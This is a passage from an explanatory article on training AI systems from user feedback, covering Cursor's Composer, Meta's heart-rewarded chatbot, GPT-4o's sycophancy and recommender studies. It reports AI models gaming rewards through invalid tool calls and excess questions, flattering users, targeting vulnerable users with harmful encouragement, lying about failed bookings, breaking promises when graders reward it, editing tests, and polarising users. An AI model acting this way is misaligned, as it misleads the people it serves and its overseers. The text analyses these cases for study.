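Some companies already retrain a model repeatedly on their users' reactions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, does so several times a day and has described two exploits in detail. Meta and OpenAI have reported what happened when they trained chatbots on emoji reactions and thumbs-up ratings. These accounts come from the companies that built the systems, so they show that an exploit happened, but not how many others went unnoticed or unpublished.

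### Cursor: avoiding a bad score

Cursor first trained on live feedback with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how to make such a model stay silent when it has nothing useful to suggest. Suppose the designers want a suggestion to appear only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. They can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion has an expected reward of

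$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

which is above 0 exactly when $p$ is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the length of the suggestion. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss far fewer.

Tab's designers chose that zero, but Composer, Cursor's agent for larger programming tasks, found one that nobody had intended. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the training loop. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours. In live tests on Composer 1.5, the share of edits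 that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Cursor's Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward for failing.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding. Trying has an expected reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, while a broken call is discarded and earns 0. A broken call therefore has a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, trying is better whenever there is any chance of success.

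Training can make broken calls more likely even though they never appear in the training data. It moves probability away from recorded failures, as it did from logged translations, and some of that probability goes to broken calls. No negative example pushes it back. On average, leaving broken calls out of the data has the same effect as giving each one a reward of 0. The policy that avoided every logged answer in the five-record example gained from negative rewards in the same way. Many training methods first subtract the average reward from each reward. If that average covers only the examples the company kept, a broken call counts as an average result, which is still better than trying a task that is harder than average.

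Of the four routes, the broken calls best fit errors in the estimate. The average reward on the examples Cursor kept was no longer a good estimate of how all requests turned out, because failures were being left out. Counting every request would have exposed the problem. The broken calls could also be called reward tampering, since Composer's actions determined whether a failure entered the record, and the designers relied on the record to include failures. However, Cursor set the filter, and Composer neither changed it nor influenced how users judged its work.

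In the second, less obvious exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward comes from the edits it makes, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward favoured questions well beyond that point. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Jackson and colleagues had not caught the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. The original reward was wrong because it scored an unnecessary question above a risky edit that the user had asked for.

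Cursor also watches for new habits when it trains on simulated tasks. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one case in which the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and another in which it stopped using any tool except the terminal. When Cursor finds such behaviour, it adds rewards and penalties, including a penalty for writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

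GitHub had a related problem with Copilot, another code completion tool. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate and found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning made its completions too long by padding them with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for needless comments. The padding may not have come from users' feedback, because GitHub lists the aims of that training as quality, relevance and helpfulness.

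### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on a live product gives a model more to exploit, from how the company collects data to how it computes the reward. They argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing contradicts that score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done, so each attempted exploit in effect serves as a bug report.

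Cursor has reasons to distrust simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks to get more reward. Cursor also reports that using synthetic tasks on a large scale led to unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5, which it trained on 25 times as many such tasks as Composer 2.

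But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues themselves say. Both of Composer's exploits worked because the reward didn't. A user whose request ended in a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor's filter removed the example before their annoyance could affect the reward. Users can expose cheating only if they notice and dislike it, and if their reaction reaches the training data.

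Cursor keeps the cycle short so that the data stays *on-policy*, meaning that the model it is updating also produced the data. For Tab, Jackson and colleagues explain that their training method estimates how a small change to the model would affect its average reward, and that this estimate is unbiased only if the current model chose the actions. Importance weights could correct for older data, but they would add noise.

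The Composer team already needs large batches to see progress through the noise. It says older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it stops helping. Suppose clarifying questions improve results until Composer asks them on 10% of requests, and the log comes from a version that asked them on 5%. Training on that log will keep pushing Composer to ask more questions, however many it asks now, while training on a fresh log from a version that asks them on 12% of requests would push it to ask fewer.

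But fresh data can't correct a wrong reward, and Composer learned to avoid edits even while training in this fast loop. Each update also stays close to the log it came from, but many small updates can still move a model far from where it started, as with the news site that retrained under a cap of 10.

### Meta's "Love" reactions

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts to train a model. They chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts were more strongly correlated with whether new users were still active in their second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in a user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The correlation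 may exist because people who like a chatbot are more likely both to send hearts and to stay.

The researchers built a dataset of a million logged responses, in which they raised the share with hearts to 10%. They trained a reward model on it to predict the probability that a response would get a heart. Then they trained a chatbot on three rewards, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and a varying weight on predicted hearts. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from models trained on the judgements of paid annotators. A KL penalty limited how far the chatbot could move from the original.

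Finally, the researchers randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts. Helpfulness dropped 16% in the version that gained 28% more hearts, which is hard to reconcile with the statement in Han and colleagues' summary that helpfulness and safety held up.

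The larger gain is statistically solid, but the smaller one is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and may be too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

The aggressive version overused phrases like "bye, sending love!" and sometimes said goodbye on every turn when a user typed gibberish. The researchers found this by reading responses and traced it to the training data. People often send a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

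But the farewells can explain only a small part of the gain. The aggressive version added "bye" to about 2% more of its messages. If each of those messages became twice as likely to get a heart, the total would rise by about 2%, but it rose by 28%. Most of the increase probably came from a warmer tone, which Han and colleagues describe as the most visible change. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. They don't measure whether a more cheerful chatbot serves those users better.

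Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta counted hearts per message, so a chatbot could raise its score by ending conversations sooner, without pleasing anyone more. For example, one heart at the end of a ten-message conversation gives a rate of 10%, but the rate would be 20% if the chatbot ended the conversation after five messages and still got the heart.

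The reward was wrong in this case, although it was estimated well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, predicted hearts correlated at 0.95 with the hearts that users actually sent. The live test confirmed that training had produced more hearts, so a better estimator would not have helped. Han and colleagues dealt with the problem by trying several weights and judged the moderate version to be a healthy balance. They suggest that a future version could reward predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a farewell would count when the user is leaving but not in the middle of a conversation.

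The reward model also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

Meta's researchers found the farewells during a test, but OpenAI found a similar problem only after releasing a model to everyone. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

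OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which produced responses that were supportive but disingenuous. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers.

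Adding a reward can weaken the others even if their weights stay the same. In Meta's baseline, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 out of a total of 1.0, or 70%. In the aggressive version, its weight was still 0.7 but the total was 1.3, so its share fell to 54%.

OpenAI's accounts don't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company calls its explanation an early assessment.

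Before the release, a small group of real users tried the new model in a live trial, and the results suggested that they liked it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

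Cursor's argument about unforgiving users doesn't hold here, because a programmer soon finds out if code doesn't run, but a person who receives flattering advice may be pleased with it for a long time. The live trial measured nearly the same thing as the new reward, so it confirmed that the score had improved but could not show what was wrong with the score. The main fault was a wrong reward, as with Meta's hearts.

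While monitoring the release over the following weekend, OpenAI found that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a release even when the metrics look good. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This raises the separate possibility that a model gradually changes its users.

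### An ad-writing model that increased clicks

Training on logged feedback can also work largely as its designers hoped. Advertisers on Facebook can ask a language model for variations of their ad text. Meta originally trained the model to imitate good examples. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) then trained it on records of how past ads had performed.

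Many advertisers had already tested several texts for one ad while keeping the image and target audience the same. The researchers paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as preferred. They trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to train the ad-writing model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Without a further penalty on length, the ad-writing model tended to write texts that were too long, a minor exploit of the reward model that the researchers corrected before deployment.

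Jiang and colleagues trained the model once and did not update it with the results of its own ads. They then compared it with the imitation model in a ten-week live test across 34,849 advertisers, who created about 640,000 ad variations. The click rate rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%. After adjusting for differences between advertisers, they estimated a relative gain of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

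Advertisers who had the new model also created 18.5% more variations, and Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best. Having more to choose from could have raised the click rate even if the average text had been no better, so better wording may not explain the whole increase.

Advertisers ultimately want sales. Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are so rare that the data on them are much noisier. Their main results cover clicks, views and the number of ads and variations, but not purchases. They also didn't assess whether the new texts were more or less accurate, or whether people were glad they had clicked. They say the model doesn't yet take into account creativity, an advertiser's instructions on tone, or the variety of ads on the platform.

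The live test rules out the first route as the whole explanation, because real people did click more often. It can't rule out a wrong reward, since misleading texts could also have raised clicks. The system has some protection against this because an advertiser must select a text before anyone else sees it, and most advertisers have reason to avoid false claims about their products. The published results show no exploit comparable to Meta's farewells, but click rates would not have revealed one.

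### When only a few users are vulnerable

In these cases, companies mostly looked at averages. Williams and colleagues' simulations suggest that averages can hide the worst behaviour. In one set of simulated conversations, people told a chatbot about a problem such as substance abuse and said they wanted to give in to it. One group of simulated users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to, while the others gave good ratings for sound advice.

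Williams and colleagues found that even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they had revealed about themselves. It encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Targeting gets the best ratings because encouraging harmful behaviour in everyone would displease the other 98%. The chatbot could still target vulnerable users when their descriptions didn't mention that they were gullible.

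If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests can also miss how the chatbot treats these users if the test prompts contain none of the cues it responds to. The chatbot trained with 2% of users vulnerable scored about the same as the original on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing in data from ordinary safety training, but this had little effect on the simulated therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It also improved scores on some safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

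Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Removing a harmful conversation also means that the chatbot gets no negative reward for it, a problem Cursor found with broken tool calls. Williams and colleagues also tried keeping the harmful conversations as negative examples, as Cursor's remedy did, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. A filter can only supply negative examples of harm that it detects, and it often missed the subtler forms.

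In the therapy conversations, the reward was wrong, because the vulnerable users already wanted encouragement and rated it highly. The advice on risky decisions is closer to feedback tampering.

The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the prompts that determined what each one would reward. The experiment therefore can't measure how many ChatGPT users resemble the vulnerable 2%. It does show that a model can learn to find such a group, if one exists, through fairly simple training. The researchers used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and saw similar effects in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion.

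### Do models come to aim at reward itself?

Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" how to avoid negative rewards, which suggests that the model knew how it was scored and acted on that knowledge. The behavior doesn't require such knowledge. If broken calls on hard tasks happen to go unpunished, training will make them more common even in a model that has no concept of reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigate the stronger possibility. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it has some representation of the process that grades it and adapts its behaviour to what it believes that process rewards. If Composer were reward-seeking, it would make fewer broken calls as soon as it believed that Cursor counted them as failures, whereas a model that had only learned a habit would keep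 making them until it was retrained.

A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the automated grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies wrote code in different styles, the direction of the difference showed whose preference had more influence.

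They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The models' choices changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so they weren't just becoming more responsive to documents in general. The trend toward the grader was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

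In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could only finish its task with that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
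|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. A test that the model associates with honesty would therefore make it look more honest than it is. The researchers found the same pattern in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

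Learning to reward hack seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models to exploit coding tests. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original models on a simple choice of code style. One hacking model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its original, and the other shifted by 15, compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits, which suggests these models had learned something broader than the exploits themselves.

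The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment, so a negative result on a new model could mean only that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. More importantly for logged feedback, the grader was an automated process that scored code. Nobody has shown in the same way that training on hearts or thumbs-up ratings makes a chatbot aim at the ratings themselves. The worry is reasonable because tracking whatever determines the reward works in many different tasks, and it would also work when users' ratings determine the reward.

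A model that aims at reward might eventually try to alter it. In the 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, this happened only after a carefully designed series of training tasks and, as Williams and colleagues point out, only in very rare cases. Redwood's two models could edit the files that contained their tests, and ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to teach them to change the tests instead of solving the problems. Since the tests determined the reward, this was wireheading in the narrow sense. Composer's two exploits relied on what the scoring code did not count, without changing the code.

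## Can a learner that only reads a log come to influence its users?

A learner that only reads a log can influence users because the policy it produces chooses what they see. IPS and CRM score each action only by the reward recorded for it, so they give an action no credit for making later users easier to please. Repeated retraining can still reinforce such a change. Learners that train on whole sequences of interactions do credit actions for this effect, and in simulations they have learned to cause it.

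### One page view and the next

Bottou and colleagues describe Bing's ad system as a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. A page view starts with the user's intent and the ads available from advertisers. The intent leads to a query, and the query and available ads determine which ads are eligible and what their advertisers bid. The system scores the eligible ads, chooses which to display and sets their prices. The user's clicks depend on the displayed ads and the original intent, and revenue depends on the clicks and prices.

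No arrow points to the user's intent or to the stock of ads. Under the isolation assumption, each page view gets an independent draw of both from the same unknown distribution, so nothing that happens on one page can affect another.

Bottou and colleagues also link copies of this graph for successive pages seen by the same user, so that the ads and clicks on one page influence what the user wants on the next. Too many irrelevant ads, for example, can lead people to ignore ads or switch to a competing site. Advertisers likewise adjust their bids to past results. Each page contributes very little, and the effects become measurable only after a few weeks.

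They still do most of their analysis with the single-page graph, because the linked version amounts to one enormous trial and statistical methods need many repeated ones. This narrows the question to how the system would have performed with other settings if users and advertisers had not reacted to the change.

A learner that relies on this assumption chooses its next policy by solving

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_t}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\bar r_t(x,a)\Big],$$

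where $D_t$ is the mix of contexts in round $t$ and $\bar r_t$ gives the average rewards in that round. Neither changes during the search. If two policies would earn the same reward from this round's readers, they tie, even if one of them would turn next month's readers into eager clickers. The learner therefore gains nothing from changing later users. But once the site deploys $\pi_{t+1}$, that policy affects the readers of later rounds, and their clicks become the next training data.

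### Habituation without a motive

Suppose a site chooses between a plain item and a sensational one. Readers click on the plain item 10% of the time. Ordinary readers click on the sensational item 9% of the time, but readers habituated to such items click on it 30% of the time. The site can't tell the two groups apart. If a share $h$ of readers is habituated, the sensational item's click rate is $0.09+0.21h$, which exceeds 0.10 once $h$ is above about 4.8%.

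At first nobody is habituated. The site shows the plain item on 90% of visits and, to explore, the sensational one on the other 10%. After each round it retrains on the latest log and shows the item with the higher estimated click rate on 90% of visits. If the site showed only the sensational item for a round, a tenth of the ordinary readers would become habituated, so showing it on 10% of visits habituates 1% of them and showing it on 90% habituates 9%. For now, we assume that nobody loses the habit and that the logs are long enough to make every estimate exact.

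| Log from round | Habituated readers | Plain item's click rate | Sensational item's click rate | Retraining favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 9.0% | plain |
| 5 | 3.9% | 10% | 9.8% | plain |
| 6 | 4.9% | 10% | 10.03% | sensational |
| 8 | 14.3% | 10% | 12.0% | sensational |
| 10 | 29.1% | 10% | 15.1% | sensational |
| 16 | 59.7% | 10% | 21.5% | sensational |

Each training step correctly found the item that current readers clicked on more, and none gave credit for habituation. The exploration that IPS depends on was enough to start the process, and after round 6 each retraining favoured the item that readers had become more likely to click on because they had been shown it. The site's live results would look better than predicted, because readers kept clicking more than they had in the previous log.

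If the designers had assumed that the system would not influence readers' tastes, this would be feedback tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, even though the learner had no incentive to tamper.

A feedback loop can also form without changing users' tastes, as when a system shows popular ads in larger type, an example Amodei and colleagues describe. Suppose two equally good ads each get clicks from 5% of users in small type and 8% in large type. By chance, one gets 6% in the first log and the other 4%. The system enlarges the first ad, and in the next log they get 8% and 5%, so the early luck now looks like a lasting difference in quality. Randomising the type size and including it in the logged action would show that the ads do equally well at each size. That remedy doesn't work for habituation, because the sensational item really does get more clicks from the readers it has changed.

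Amodei and colleagues point out that companies can catch ad systems with obviously broken feedback loops in testing, or replace them after bad results, temporarily losing some revenue. They expect the problem to be worse with complicated rewards and systems that act over longer periods. The site with habituated users is harder to catch because its results are good by its own measure.

### Learners that count later rewards

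If a quarter of habituated readers lose the habit in each round, the habituated share levels off at 3.8% with 10% exposure. This is below the threshold, so a site that learns one step at a time keeps showing the plain item indefinitely.

A learner that maximizes total clicks over many rounds would switch to the sensational item. If it showed only that item, the share of habituated readers would approach 28.6% and the click rate would approach 15%. The first-round click rate would be 9%, one percentage point lower than the plain item's, but showing the sensational item would create readers who click more later. This learner has an incentive to change its users because its objective includes the clicks that the change produces.

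*Reinforcement learning* methods learn from the consequences of actions. Many of them maximise a sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how YouTube used one of these methods on logged feedback to choose among millions of videos. The logs arrived every several hours and came from a mixture of earlier recommenders. The reward was based on signals such as clicks and watch time, and each recommendation was credited with its own reward plus the discounted rewards that followed it.

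Importance weights can become very large over a sequence of recommendations. The exact weight includes the product of the weights for each recommendation, so if the new policy were twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 recommendations, the product would be over a million. Chen and colleagues kept only the weight of the current recommendation, which makes the estimates slightly biased but much less variable. In effect, the learner credited a video with what users watched after it when older policies chose the later videos.

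*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation that illustrates why some correction was necessary. Ten items had rewards from 1 to 10, and the logging policy showed the worst ones most often. The learner found the best item when it used weights to correct for this, but without them it settled on mid-range items, which combined moderate reward with moderate exposure. In live tests on YouTube, each tested component of the system changed watch time by less than 1%.

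Watch time can rise because the recommendations suit people better or because people's tastes have changed, and total watch time doesn't distinguish between the two. The YouTube results show that a company trained a recommender from logs with an objective that could reward changing users, but they don't establish that the recommender changed them.

Newer systems don't necessarily look further ahead. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) argues that some recent recommenders trained by reinforcement learning mainly learn to agree with an existing ranking model rather than optimise long-term reward. The paper's own music recommender, trained on logs, adds up likes and listening time over consecutive recommendations. A reward ten songs later counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, so any incentive to change the listener is limited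 to one session. Matveev and colleagues keep several of the weights that Chen and colleagues dropped, and report higher estimated rewards as a result. They tested the system only offline, partly with a model that simulates listeners' reactions.

### When short-sighted training fails

Designers might hope to avoid the incentive to influence users by rewarding only the next click. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested how reliably this works. They built small tasks in which a learner could do better later by changing its own future data, then checked whether learners that were supposed to ignore the future actually ignored it.

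One task is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round, so a program that maximizes only its current score should defect. In another task, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. If it predicts above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round.

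Ordinary training almost never produced the far-sighted behaviour, but *population-based training* often did, particularly with many learners. This method trains a group of learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner is still trained only to do well in the current round, but selection favours learners whose earlier actions made their current data easier.

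A company could make the same kind of selection by hand. Suppose the news site shows one group of new readers only the plain item and another group only the sensational item for three rounds, then keeps the policy with the higher click rate in the last round. If readers lose none of the habit they form, the plain item would get 10% in that round and the sensational item 13%, up from 9% in the first. This selection rewards the change in readers even if neither policy's training rewarded it.

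The experiment also found a failure that occurred without any selection. In three of five runs, a program that was supposed to ignore the future cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It used *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Because the program tended to repeat its last move, it mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation and defection after defection, so it overestimated the value of cooperating.

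Pooled logs can mislead a site in a similar way. If most records of the sensational item come from months when many readers were already habituated, its average click rate is too high for a fair comparison. Weighting each record by the propensity for that visit, rather than by a single average for the whole period, corrects this because each month then has the same weight for both items.

Krueger and his co-authors also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network that predicted clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with ordinary training and 20 with population-based training.

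Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the mix of users faster and changed their interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically had only one type of user. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused larger changes when accuracy was above 60% and smaller changes when it was below.

The researchers built the changes in users into the simulation, so the result is about how training methods respond to an opportunity to influence users, not how often that opportunity exists. Moving learners between separate environments, so that they could not benefit from their own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the small tasks but did not work well in the news simulation.

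### Recommenders that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a learner that was meant to plan ahead. Their program made 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for each click. The five users differed in how likely they were to click on each source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. When a partisan user saw a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's posts tended to rise, to a maximum of 75%.

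The program learned a three-stage strategy for the left-wing users. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. By then the users had become more partisan, and it showed them left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users and mostly gave the centrist user what they already liked.

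An illustrative calculation shows how the strategy can increase total clicks. Showing the strong left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks, because the chance of a click is 10% instead of 40%. Suppose it also raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing post from 40% to 44%. The expected gain then exceeds the loss if at least eight left-wing recommendations follow. A learner that maximizes only the next click would never show the right-wing post.

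Polarising people wasn't necessary for a good score. A simple strategy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source got similar totals. The program still learned the polarising strategy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it, and used it on new types of users too. They based the polarisation effect on social media research but simplified it greatly, and a 30-step session with five kinds of users is much simpler than a real platform.

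Kasirzadeh and Evans call this behaviour *user tampering*. A system exploits user tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced had recommendations not affected preferences. The definition therefore excludes influence that occurred without shaping the policy. Applied to the whole series of retrainings, it would also cover the habituated news site, which would have kept the plain item if readers' tastes had been fixed. But they have in mind systems that could learn to influence users as a means to higher reward, and none of the site's training steps created that incentive.

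Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that user tampering is not reward tampering, because the rule that turns a click into a point never changes and users are part of the environment that the system acts on. They prefer the term "transition tampering", since the system changes how users respond. Everitt and colleagues' category of feedback tampering is broader, because it includes acting on the people whose reactions supply the reward. The disagreement matters in practice because some proposed remedies for reward tampering assume that the system learns about fixed preferences, whereas a recommender can change those preferences.

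### Learning to shift preferences from a log

Kasirzadeh and Evans's program learned by interacting with its simulated users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also tested a recommender that learned only from past interactions. Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, and it drifts towards whatever the user expects to find rewarding. Users whose tastes point in some directions choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

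Carroll and colleagues scored each user's chosen items in three ways: by the user's tastes at that moment, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender that shifts people's tastes can do well on the first score and badly on the other two. The "penalised" recommenders were trained on all three scores together. The recommenders in the last two rows of the table were trained entirely in a model of users fitted to logged interactions, then tested on the simulated users themselves.

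| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Long-horizon, trained from logs | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| Long-horizon, trained from logs, penalised | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

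The long-horizon recommender got more engagement than the one-step version by shifting users toward tastes that made them engage more. What users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The one-step recommender also shifted users' tastes, but less.

The recommender in the fifth row is the most relevant to logged feedback. It had no contact with users during training, yet it shifted their tastes about as much as the one that trained by interacting with them. The log's sequences of recommendations and choices were enough for a model to predict how users would change. A learner can't rewrite past rewards if the log is frozen, but it can still learn which recommendations will change future users in ways that increase its reward.

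Penalising shifts in users' tastes greatly reduced them but also lowered engagement somewhat, and the penalty also worked with the model fitted to logs. But designers must judge which changes are acceptable, because people also change their tastes for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which shifting tastes would raise engagement, and they warn that real users are more complex and that not every real system will offer the same opportunity. They also note that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate users in practice.

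### Experiments with real people

Most of the recent evidence concerns political attitudes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a website that imitated YouTube. They manipulated the recommendations to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics blame for polarisation, and found that more partisan recommendations did not detectably polarise attitudes.

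This is good evidence against large immediate effects, but it can't rule out a slow change over months of daily use, because participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The kind of habituation in the news example could also occur without any change in political opinions.

In an experiment on the social network X, researchers changed the feeds of 1,256 US users without the platform's cooperation and found that the ranking affected political hostility, as The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) suggests that earlier studies had mixed results because they used blunt changes, such as showing posts in chronological order or adding posts from the other party. The researchers instead used a language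 model to target hostile partisan content more directly. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautions against generalising from the size of the effect. The experiment took place during the most heated part of the 2024 election campaign, with users whose feeds were already full of politics, and measured only short-term effects.

These results make it plausible that ranking can change how people feel, at least when it targets emotionally charged content. In both studies, researchers decided what to promote, so neither tested whether a recommender trained on engagement would learn to use such an effect. A more direct test would assign separate groups of users to one-step and long-horizon recommenders, retrain each recommender on its own group's log for several months, and compare the groups' tastes.

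### What can engineers do about the feedback?

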